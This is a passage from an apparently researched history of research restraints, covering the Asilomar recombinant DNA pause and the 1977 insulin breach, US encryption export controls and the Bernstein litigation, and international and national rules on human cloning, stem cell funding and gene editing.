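At first the guidelines bound only NIH's own laboratories and the scientists it funded. Other federal agencies then agreed to apply them to their grants, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). A university that broke the rules could lose its funding, but companies spending their own money didn't have to follow them, though many did. Each university had a biosafety committee to supervise the work. NIH also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they had used, so that other scientists could check it.

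### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked the university. On the day NIH published its guidelines, Vellucci held a public hearing. He asked about Frankenstein, among other things, and scientists tried to explain plasmids. Two weeks later the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on work that required a P3 or P4 laboratory, the two highest containment levels. The council later extended the moratorium.

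The council also appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. Its members visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between two Nobel laureates. Early in 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with some additions, and the council made their recommendations city law. The ordinance applied to everyone in Cambridge, including companies, which closed the largest gap in the federal system within the city.

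Other towns considered their own rules. In Congress, Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. In early 1977 most observers assumed that a bill would pass, and by 1978 members had introduced 16.

Congress passed no law regulating recombinant DNA research. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to a split between members who wanted strong penalties and those who trusted scientists or local government. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan, 1997), written for the US bioethics commission that was then considering a ban on human cloning, adds that NIH had brought nonscientists onto its committee, biologists had found that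 bacteria swap genes across species in nature, the first useful genes had been cloned, and scientists had lobbied hard. By contrast, from 1978 British law required laboratories, including private ones, to notify the authorities of such work.

NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations dates the end of compulsory guidelines to 1981, but the Congressional Research Service reported in July 1982 that agencies could still enforce them on the scientists they funded. The guidelines remain a condition of NIH funding, though most routine work is exempt.

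### The insulin breach

The best-documented violation happened in early 1977, when several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin. Scientists at UCSF wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid made in Boyer's laboratory. NIH's committee approved it in January, but nobody could use it until the agency's director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher, heard about the approval by telephone and began work without realising that certification was a separate step.

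The laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February and carried on. By early March Ullrich had confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. William Rutter, the head of the department, spoke privately to NIH's deputy director, and by Rutter's account they agreed to destroy the bacteria but make no formal report. Ullrich said he destroyed them on 19 March. UCSF announced in May that it had cloned the gene with another plasmid, which NIH had certified in April.

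The university's biosafety committee first heard of the breach through rumours. The journalist Nicholas Wade made it public in *Science* on 30 September. A Senate hearing followed, and NIH took no further action. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the news had come out in the spring, Congress might have passed a stricter law.

In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case found that the researchers had knowingly continued to use the forbidden material, and that the data they published as coming from the permitted plasmid had come from pBR322. Much of the evidence came from the researchers' own notebooks and letters, though the expert who interpreted the data was Walter Gilbert of Harvard, their chief rival in the race. An appeals court ruled in 1997 that the source of the data would not have mattered to a patent examiner, and reversed the finding that the university had misled the patent office.

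Nobody was in danger, since tests completed that May showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available. NIH certified it in July. Ullrich had to repeat his work with a less safe plasmid. To comply with the rules, Gilbert's group also had to fly to a British military laboratory in 1978 to use a P4 room. The group was trying to clone human insulin but came back with rat insulin because of contamination.

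Cook-Deegan counts only one other real breach of the guidelines in those years. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy after promising not to. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

### Why the pause held

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the 1974 pause "universally observed", and Grace and Cook-Deegan agree that nobody is known to have broken it. However, nobody was inspecting laboratories. A scientist would have gained little from a secret violation, since credit comes from publishing, but the insulin case suggests that researchers could publish a result and disguise where it came from.

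The evidence also covers only open science. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building up Biopreparat, its secret germ weapons network. According to defectors, the Soviet programme later made antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax, which is close to the first type of experiment in the 1974 letter.

University scientists, though, probably did comply. Leo Szilard's attempt to stop publication on fission in 1939 failed because a leading group in Paris refused to join. In 1974 the signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the method, and few other laboratories had the enzymes, plasmids and skill to use it. This advantage would not have lasted, because the method was easy to learn. By 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects.

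Funding was also concentrated. Fredrickson, who ran NIH when it issued the guidelines, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the United States had by far the most molecular biologists, and that NIH was a major source of their support and also funded laboratories in Europe. Scientists therefore had good reason not to offend NIH, even before it had any rules to enforce.

Commercial pressure existed but was weak. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that there had "as yet been no practical application" of the technique, but Stanford had applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. One of the UCSF group's leaders was talking to Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly within two weeks of the group finding that it had the insulin gene.

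The pause was also narrow and short. It covered two types of experiment, and the signatories had promised a meeting within months, which Watson had suggested partly to limit the delay. Scientists who waited lost less than a year, and their rivals were waiting too. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers who hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, and doubts that they would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines.

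The moratorium alone cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, because they were all present together. At the time of the later breach, in 1977, NIH was still the main funder and by then had written rules and could withdraw grants, but the wait had become open-ended and the potential reward was much larger. This suggests that the moratorium's short duration and the weak competition mattered more than the funder. Scientists may also have been more frightened in 1974 than in 1977.

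### The case against Asilomar

Critics object that the scientists defined the problem so that only scientists could solve it. Grace notes that the organisers excluded the genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons from the agenda. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, told the participants that they were not competent to weigh risks against benefits, because that was "a social decision". Kennedy complained a few months later that the scientists were making public policy in private.

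Berg later defended the narrow agenda, saying that the organisers had little time and that human applications were too remote to discuss usefully, whereas a laboratory accident could happen at once. This is a fair reason for dealing with safety first, but it does not explain why biologists alone should have decided how much risk the public would bear. The members of the Cambridge board had no training in the subject and reached a workable answer in about half a year, which suggests that the biologists did not have to decide alone.

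Avoiding legislation was certainly one aim of self-regulation, as critics have also charged. Many participants wanted to show that scientists could govern themselves, and Fredrickson later used the threat of legislation to persuade them to accept NIH's rules. But it was probably not the original motive, because Berg and his colleagues started the controversy by publicising a danger that few outsiders had heard of, which risked drawing Congress's attention to their work.

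Other biologists thought the rules were too weak. Robert Sinsheimer of the California Institute of Technology argued that living things reproduce and evolve, so a mistake might be impossible to undo. Matching containment to estimated risk works badly if a single wrong estimate can cause permanent harm. His argument did not depend on the danger being likely, so the later safety record does not fully refute it.

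Watson made the opposite criticism, calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". The safety record supports his view. By February 1978 Berg had drafted a new letter reporting that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm, though he never published it. He had told a senator that the affair had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and when a television interviewer asked in March 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he did not know.

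Paul Berg, who died in February 2023, grew prouder of the effort with age. "We bungled things," he said, "but we built some sort of edifice." In 2008 he wrote that a meeting like the 1975 Asilomar conference would be harder to hold on newer subjects, because so many scientists now had commercial interests and because disputes over values were harder to resolve with technical answers.

### The fiftieth anniversary

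In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary. The meeting had more ethicists, social scientists and security specialists than the 1975 meeting had, and its agenda included biological weapons and AI. Working groups wrote separate recommendations on subjects that included mirror bacteria, but the attendees did not agree on a single set of rules.

Views of the original meeting still differed. David Baltimore, one of its organisers, told Distillations that things "would have been a lot worse" without it. *Money and murder*, an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, took a darker view of the meeting but acknowledged its huge influence on biosafety rules worldwide. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise the anniversary summit, thought people facing new technologies should recover the uncertainty of 1975, when well-informed scientists disagreed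 and were still changing their minds.

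## Encryption research and publication from 1977

During the Cold War, American law classed encryption equipment as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The rules also covered "technical data", meaning information about encryption that nobody had yet built into a product. Americans could study, sell and use any cipher at home, but publishing a paper or explaining it to a foreign colleague might count as exporting arms, so export law could restrict research.

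### Public-key encryption

In older ciphers the sender and the recipient use the same secret key, so they have to exchange it safely before they can send encrypted messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this exchange. In a public-key system each person has two keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical version that relies on multiplying two prime numbers.

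In a toy example, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3. To encrypt the number 4, the sender raises it to the third power to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The recipient keeps the 7 secret, but anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work it out, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

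According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the NSA wanted to contain this work because it feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or learn from published research that their existing ones were weak. It also worried about American codes, because governments keep encryption machines for decades. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030. But businesses needed strong encryption to protect their data from foreign sabotage, so Wallerstein thought that too much secrecy could also harm national security.

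Secrecy had already failed. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption by 1974 and kept them secret, but researchers in the United States found them independently within a few years.

### The 1977 warning and the patent orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where Hellman would speak. Meyer warned that publishing encryption research could break the arms-export rules. He gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

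Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts in Stanford's magazine that the lawyer thought publication was legal but warned that if a court found Hellman guilty, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". Two of Hellman's students had papers to give at the conference, but he presented for them while they stood on the stage, because the university could more easily defend a professor. The government prosecuted nobody. RSA's inventors had offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests.

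The government had clearer legal authority over patents. A 1951 law lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later Davida received an order not to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents. The penalty for disclosure was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

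Secrecy orders applied only to patent applicants and could not suppress anything already in print. MIT applied for its patent on RSA in December 1977, months after *Scientific American* had described the method.

### Grants and voluntary review

Inman wanted a law to restrict encryption research, much as the "born secret" rule restricts nuclear information. A declassified NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration wanted less military control over trade and universities.

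The NSA also tried to influence research grants. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, agreed to send it encryption proposals for comment, but would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing the results of two proposals, from Adleman and Rivest, would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men seek NSA support instead. NSF funded both men. Adleman had to submit any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing them, and MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest.

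The NSA had missed a better opportunity a few years before, when it approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the agency's history, his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Any scheme for licensing research in advance would have this problem, because applicants often don't know what their work will produce either.

A nine-member group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, with the NSA's general counsel, then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. It recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the agency's comments could ask a five-person committee for a second opinion, but neither authors nor journals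 had to follow the comments or the opinion. Davida, a member, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein points out that the field was unusually easy to supervise because it had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA still worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might get through. The review system lasted about a decade and, in Inman's account, fell apart as the uses of encryption multiplied.

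### Limits on key length

The government had more success controlling encryption products. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how it turned to export licences once it realised it could not control research.

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 the government agreed to let companies export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys had no more than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. Stronger products usually needed individual licences, although software solely for banking could have keys of any length. In *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress had requested, the National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

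In January 1996 an MIT student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long that machine would have needed to try every key of each length.

| Key length | Export status | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Fairly easy to export from 1992 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | Freer export from 1998 | About 2,750 years |
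| 64 bits | International limit for mass-market products from December 1998 | About 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | Usually needed a licence until January 2000 | About 10^25 years |

Specialised hardware was much faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost about $250,000. The main American standard cipher used keys of that length. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA had pressed IBM, the cipher's designer, to cut the keys from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56.

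Even a weak cipher can obstruct mass surveillance. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to test whether a message is worth recording, and that it could not do so if most messages were encrypted. In 1993 the government offered stronger, 80-bit encryption through a system called Clipper, on condition that federal agencies held copies of the keys, but few people wanted it.

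### Source code in a book

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him until January 1996, then dropped the case without giving a reason.

MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily recognise. The government did not challenge the book. Its new rules of December 1996 exempted printed code, but the government reserved the right to restrict pages that a machine could easily scan. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version of PGP and turned it back into working software.

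Officials let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a printed textbook on ciphers but not a floppy disk with code from the same book. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 1996.

### The Bernstein case

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the rules restricted encryption programs but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function turns a text into a short string of digits from which nobody can recover the original. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle, a program that uses a hash function to encrypt messages. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody added a hash function.

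The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, instructions in English, or his academic paper. He also had to register as an arms dealer, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*. He sued in 1995, and the government then conceded that the paper needed no licence.

A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. When President Clinton moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, the judge struck down the new rules too. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* compares source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs, because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction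 on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow.

The rules also lacked safeguards that might have saved them. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. An application that went to the President could wait indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal.

The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that speech keeps its protection even if it also has a function, and noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting code was more like conduct than speech, since most people want encryption software to keep their messages secret, not to discuss it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to him, but would not have struck them down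 for everyone.

The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it took no position on object code, the version a computer runs. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and court review might have survived.

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2003. The case therefore did not settle that code is speech, although people often cite it as having done so.

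The stronger precedent came in April 2000, when another appeals court ruled in a suit by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption code online. The court held that source code is protected speech, but that its function affects how far the government may regulate it. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The Supreme Court has not ruled on encryption code. An American ban on sharing AI algorithms, which some recent proposals include, would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge with an uncertain result.

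### The end of the controls

Politics and trade probably did more than the courts to end the controls. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to exempt only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. But each country applied the agreement as it liked, and European governments became less willing to cooperate after reports that an American-led network, Echelon, was intercepting their companies' communications.

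In 1999 a bill to loosen the American export controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives. That September the Clinton administration announced it would make similar changes itself, which let it keep its legal authority over exports. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export widely sold products of almost any strength after a single government review. People who posted open-source code usually only had to notify the Commerce Department. Sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment to protect national communications networks remained harder. The European Union dropped most of its internal controls in June 2000, and the United States matched it in July.

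Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which made businesses need encryption and made software harder to contain. Open-source programs had no single manufacturer for the government to license. The American military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, which government rules discouraged companies from making.

### What the controls slowed

The export controls delayed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the National Research Council found that few foreign companies offered general software with encryption built in. Intelligence officials had expected only to delay its use. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but concede that they worked for about forty of their fifty years.

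Some of this delay would have happened anyway. Few Americans used encryption either, though they could legally buy any kind. Inman later said that demand outside governments had grown much more slowly than he expected, so the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than he had feared.

The attempts to contain research itself achieved very little. Public-key encryption was published before the NSA had a policy on it, and voluntary review affected only a couple of the papers submitted by 1982. By March 1996 a security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. Many were poor, and the Council found a British one that accepted a one-character key. But major powers designed their own ciphers, so the controls could not affect some of the NSA's most important targets.

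The limits also weakened security inside the United States. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but its downloadable version had only 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. Most American users chose the download. Vermeer notes that weak "export-grade" encryption remained an option in technical standards long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites use it. In 2023 others found a related flaw in a radio system that emergency services use in many countries. Vermeer also finds some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals.

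## Human cloning and embryo research from 1997

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They had removed the nucleus (the part of a cell that holds nearly all its DNA) from a sheep's egg and replaced it with the nucleus of an udder cell. They did this with 277 eggs and got one lamb. If the method worked in people, a baby could be a genetic copy of somebody already alive.

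In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned human embryo in a womb. In research cloning, which supporters call therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from a cloned embryo a few days old, which destroys the embryo. These cells can develop into any type of cell, so scientists hoped to grow tissue that matched a patient's own. Almost everyone objected to cloned babies, but people who believe human life begins at fertilisation objected just as strongly to research cloning. Governments could not settle the disagreement over research cloning at the UN.

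### The first American restrictions

Ten days after the announcement, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked privately funded scientists to hold off. The biotechnology industry's trade association agreed at once but urged him to oppose hasty laws that might also stop useful work on cells. Clinton's bioethics commission had 90 days to report and struggled to agree on the ethics, according to *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016). The commission called reproductive cloning "morally unacceptable" but relied heavily on the health risks to the child. It recommended a legal moratorium of three to five years, drafted narrowly to protect other research.

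In 1998, a scientist announced that he would clone people before Congress could forbid it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then said that any attempt without its approval would be illegal. Some senators wanted to go further and make it a crime to create any human embryo by the Dolly method. Drug companies and medical organisations campaigned against their bill, and opponents blocked it in the Senate. Congress has still not passed a law against human cloning.

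### The French and German proposal

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a treaty against reproductive cloning. A few researchers had said they intended to clone a baby soon, and the two governments feared these researchers would move to a country that had no law against it. According to the UN account of the meeting, the German delegate, Christian Much, said the proposal left out research cloning because only a narrow text offered a chance to "win the race". France and Germany hoped to have a treaty before the end of 2003.

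In December 2001 the Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a committee open to all states. The Assembly's legal committee, on which every member state sits, debated the subject in October 2002. By then the French and German text had 50 co-sponsors, and the United States, Spain and others had put forward a rival plan for a treaty against all cloning that produced human embryos, with a moratorium until the treaty was ready.

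According to the United Nations record, the American delegate said a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be hard to enforce where laboratories could lawfully clone embryos for research. Supporters of the wider ban also feared that forbidding only reproductive cloning would imply approval of research cloning. Liechtenstein's delegate answered that the narrow treaty would not encourage unethical behaviour in any state, and that any state could still ban research cloning at home. According to Much, trying to ban everything might ban nothing, which would benefit "fraudulent doctors and obscure religious sects".

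Delegates suggested several compromises, including a permanent ban on reproductive cloning combined with a temporary ban on research cloning, and a treaty with optional sections. The committee adopted none of them and postponed the matter for a year.

### Eighty votes to seventy-nine

Costa Rica led the campaign for a total ban in 2003. Its draft resolution had 45 sponsors, including the United States, and would have encouraged states to prohibit "any research, experiment, development or application" of human cloning techniques until a treaty was ready. This was literally a ban on research, and it was stricter than American law, as The Washington Times (2003) pointed out.

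Belgium's rival draft had 14 sponsors, including Britain, China and Japan. It would have required states to forbid reproductive cloning and to control research cloning through their choice of a ban, a moratorium or legislation.

The legal committee never voted on either draft. On 6 November Iran, speaking for the 57-member Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the subject for two years. Belgium supported the delay because it thought a vote on the drafts would divide the members. Uganda belonged to the Islamic group but opposed the delay because it had sponsored the Costa Rican text. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, a chronology of the talks, lists France, Germany, Britain, China and Russia among those in favour and the United States among those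 against.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* counts 17 countries as absent. According to Aschwanden's *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two*, the United States and Costa Rica tried to reverse the decision in the full Assembly, but apparently found they lacked the votes for their own treaty. In December the Assembly agreed to return to the subject in 2004 instead of 2005. Britain's deputy ambassador said that supporters of the total ban had "effectively destroyed the possibility" of the ban everyone wanted, on reproductive cloning. WWRN's *UN Delays Work on Human Cloning Treaty for a Year*, a reposted press report, adds that Britain would not take part in negotiating a worldwide ban on research cloning.

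### The declaration of 2005

The same two camps disagreed again in October 2004. On 19 November they gave up on a treaty and agreed to work from Italy's draft declaration, according to the United Nations' *LEGAL COMMITTEE TEXT CALLS FOR FURTHER DISCUSSIONS ON HUMAN CLONING*. The draft asked states to prohibit attempts to create "human life" through cloning. Britain and others thought that phrase could cover an embryo in a dish.

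The final version calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that thinks all cloning violates human dignity can read this as a total ban. South Africa, which regarded research cloning as a way of protecting life, read it as allowing that research. The review *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* calls the wording "deliberately flexible".

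In the UN legal committee on 18 February 2005, Belgium tried to replace the paragraph on cloning in the draft Declaration on Human Cloning and lost by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions. The committee then approved the declaration by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions. Germany voted in favour, but its delegate said it was not a day to celebrate because fewer than half the members had voted for the text, according to the United Nations' *LEGAL COMMITTEE RECOMMENDS UN DECLARATION ON HUMAN CLONING TO GENERAL ASSEMBLY* (2005).

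The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 of the 191 members were absent, and seven later said they had meant to vote in favour. Even with those seven, fewer than half the members would have supported it. France and Germany, which had started the process together, voted on opposite sides. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the United States had worked for the declaration behind the scenes.

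Britain, China, India, Japan and South Korea all voted against the declaration and said that their policies on research cloning would not change. Canada and Norway also voted against it, although both countries already banned every form of human cloning. Norway objected to a text without general agreement. The vote is therefore a poor measure of how many governments supported research cloning.

### Why the narrow ban failed

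Both camps wanted to forbid reproductive cloning, but each preferred no treaty to the other side's treaty. Costa Rica and the United States thought a narrow treaty would allow laboratories to create embryos provided they destroyed them. Britain and Belgium thought a wide treaty would end research that might cure disease. The procedure for postponing a vote made it easy to end up with no treaty.

The American point about enforcement has some merit, because a laboratory with cloned embryos has most of what it needs to attempt a birth. But a total ban would have been harder to check than a narrow one, because inspectors would have needed to find microscopic embryos in closed laboratories. A DNA test can identify a cloned child, though only after the birth the treaty was meant to prevent.

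UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, took up the question again in 2008. Its expert working group recommended a treaty against reproductive cloning that year, decided in 2009 that more discussion would be enough, and recommended a treaty or moratorium in 2010 (Langlois 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). Germany and Brazil thought a treaty premature. One expert asked why a treaty was too early in 2010 if it had been timely in 2001. UNESCO dropped the idea in 2011. In 2015 its committee of governments welcomed a renewed call for a ban, but no negotiations followed.

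Nobody has produced a verified human clone, but the declaration probably did little to prevent one. Cloning remains inefficient and dangerous in animals closely related to people. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the birth of two cloned monkeys after implanting 79 embryos in 21 females. Research cloning also proved harder than its supporters expected. A South Korean team that claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos had faked its results. Scientists in Oregon were the first to succeed, in 2013. By then a Japanese group had found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, which removed much of the demand for cloned embryos.

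### European treaties and national laws

Europe has binding international rules. In April 1997, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature. Article 18 bans creating human embryos for research, although members may allow research on embryos left over from fertility treatment.

A protocol of January 1998 added a ban on "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", living or dead, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*. The protocol does not define "human being". When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it took the term to mean a person who had been born. The same ambiguity later caused difficulty at the UN, but here governments could sign and attach their own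 interpretations.

By 2017, 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified the cloning protocol, according to Langlois. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly reports that 30 states are bound by the main convention. Britain and Germany have joined neither. The Council's *Human Rights and Biomedicine (Additional Protocol)* (1998) requires each member to set its own penalties, includes no inspectors, and lets a state leave the protocol on about three months' notice.

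National criminal laws carry most of the weight. All the countries in this table forbid reproductive cloning, but they disagree about research.

| Country | Year of the law | Maximum prison term for reproductive cloning | Cloning embryos for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1990 | 5 years | Forbidden |
| Japan | 2000 | 10 years | Allowed under strict conditions |
| Britain | 2001 | 10 years | Allowed with a licence |
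| Australia | 2002 | 15 years | Forbidden at first, allowed with a licence since 2006 |
| France | 2004 | 30 years | Forbidden |
| Canada | 2004 | 10 years | Forbidden |

A British Act of 1990 regulated embryos and defined them in terms of fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge ruled that a cloned embryo fell outside the Act because it was not created by fertilisation. Within three weeks Parliament made reproductive cloning a crime, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. Langlois notes that many national laws refer specifically to the method that produced Dolly, so they may not cover newer techniques.

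### The limit on stem cell funding

The American government has mostly restricted embryo research by refusing to pay for it. In 1974 Congress imposed a four-month moratorium on funding research with living embryos and fetuses. Officials lifted it in 1975 but required an ethics board to review each proposal. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so no one could approve proposals and the pause continued. Congress turned the pause into a formal ban in 1985 and lifted the ban in 1993. Since 1996 Congress has used a clause in every annual health budget to forbid funding for research that destroys embryos.

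The clause did not stop the research. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells with private money, in a laboratory separate from his federally funded one. The government then had to decide whether it could pay for research on cells that others had extracted. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed it, but only for cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that existed by that date. Officials said more than 60 lines qualified, but scientists could obtain only about 20. President Obama extended funding to newer lines in 2009.

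Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the 2001 policy slowed American research. They counted later papers that cited the founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating American from foreign authors. Counting American papers before and after the policy would not have been enough, because the field was growing everywhere. They also compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that took shape at about the same time and faced no such limit.

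To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that in the comparison field both American and foreign papers double from 100 to 200. In stem cell research, foreign papers also double, but American papers rise only from 100 to 130. Without the policy, American papers would probably have reached 200, so the American total is 70 papers, or 35%, below the expected level.

American stem cell research fell an estimated 35 to 40% below the expected level after the policy, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at leading universities and those who worked with foreign partners were mainly responsible for the later recovery. The estimate relies on citations, which measure research activity rather than medical progress, and it assumes that the two fields would otherwise have developed alike. Still, this is better evidence than exists for most research restrictions, which usually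 have no comparison group.

The policy delayed American work and changed who did it, while scientists abroad carried on. Private donors and state governments replaced some of the missing federal money. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for a state stem cell research programme, created largely because of the federal limit. Herzog and Parson think the restrictions did the most harm to early research, which was too far from a product to attract investors.

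### Calls for restraint on gene editing

In 2012, scientists learned to cut DNA at a chosen place with CRISPR, a cheap and accurate editing tool adapted from bacteria. Doctors can use it on a patient's blood cells without the changes passing to the patient's children. Changes to an egg, sperm or early embryo are heritable, because they can reach every cell of the resulting child and pass to that child's descendants.

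In March 2015 two groups of scientists published appeals that differed much as the two camps at the UN had. Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company, and four colleagues asked scientists to stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory, because they feared that public anger would spread to treatments for living patients. The other group included David Baltimore and Paul Berg, organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting. It discouraged any attempt to produce a gene-edited child but wanted research to continue. The next month a team in Guangzhou reported that it had edited 86 embryos that could not have developed into babies, and that the edits had caused many errors.

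The narrower position prevailed. In a non-binding statement in December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible" to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. They supported laboratory research, and British regulators licensed an embryo-editing project two months later.

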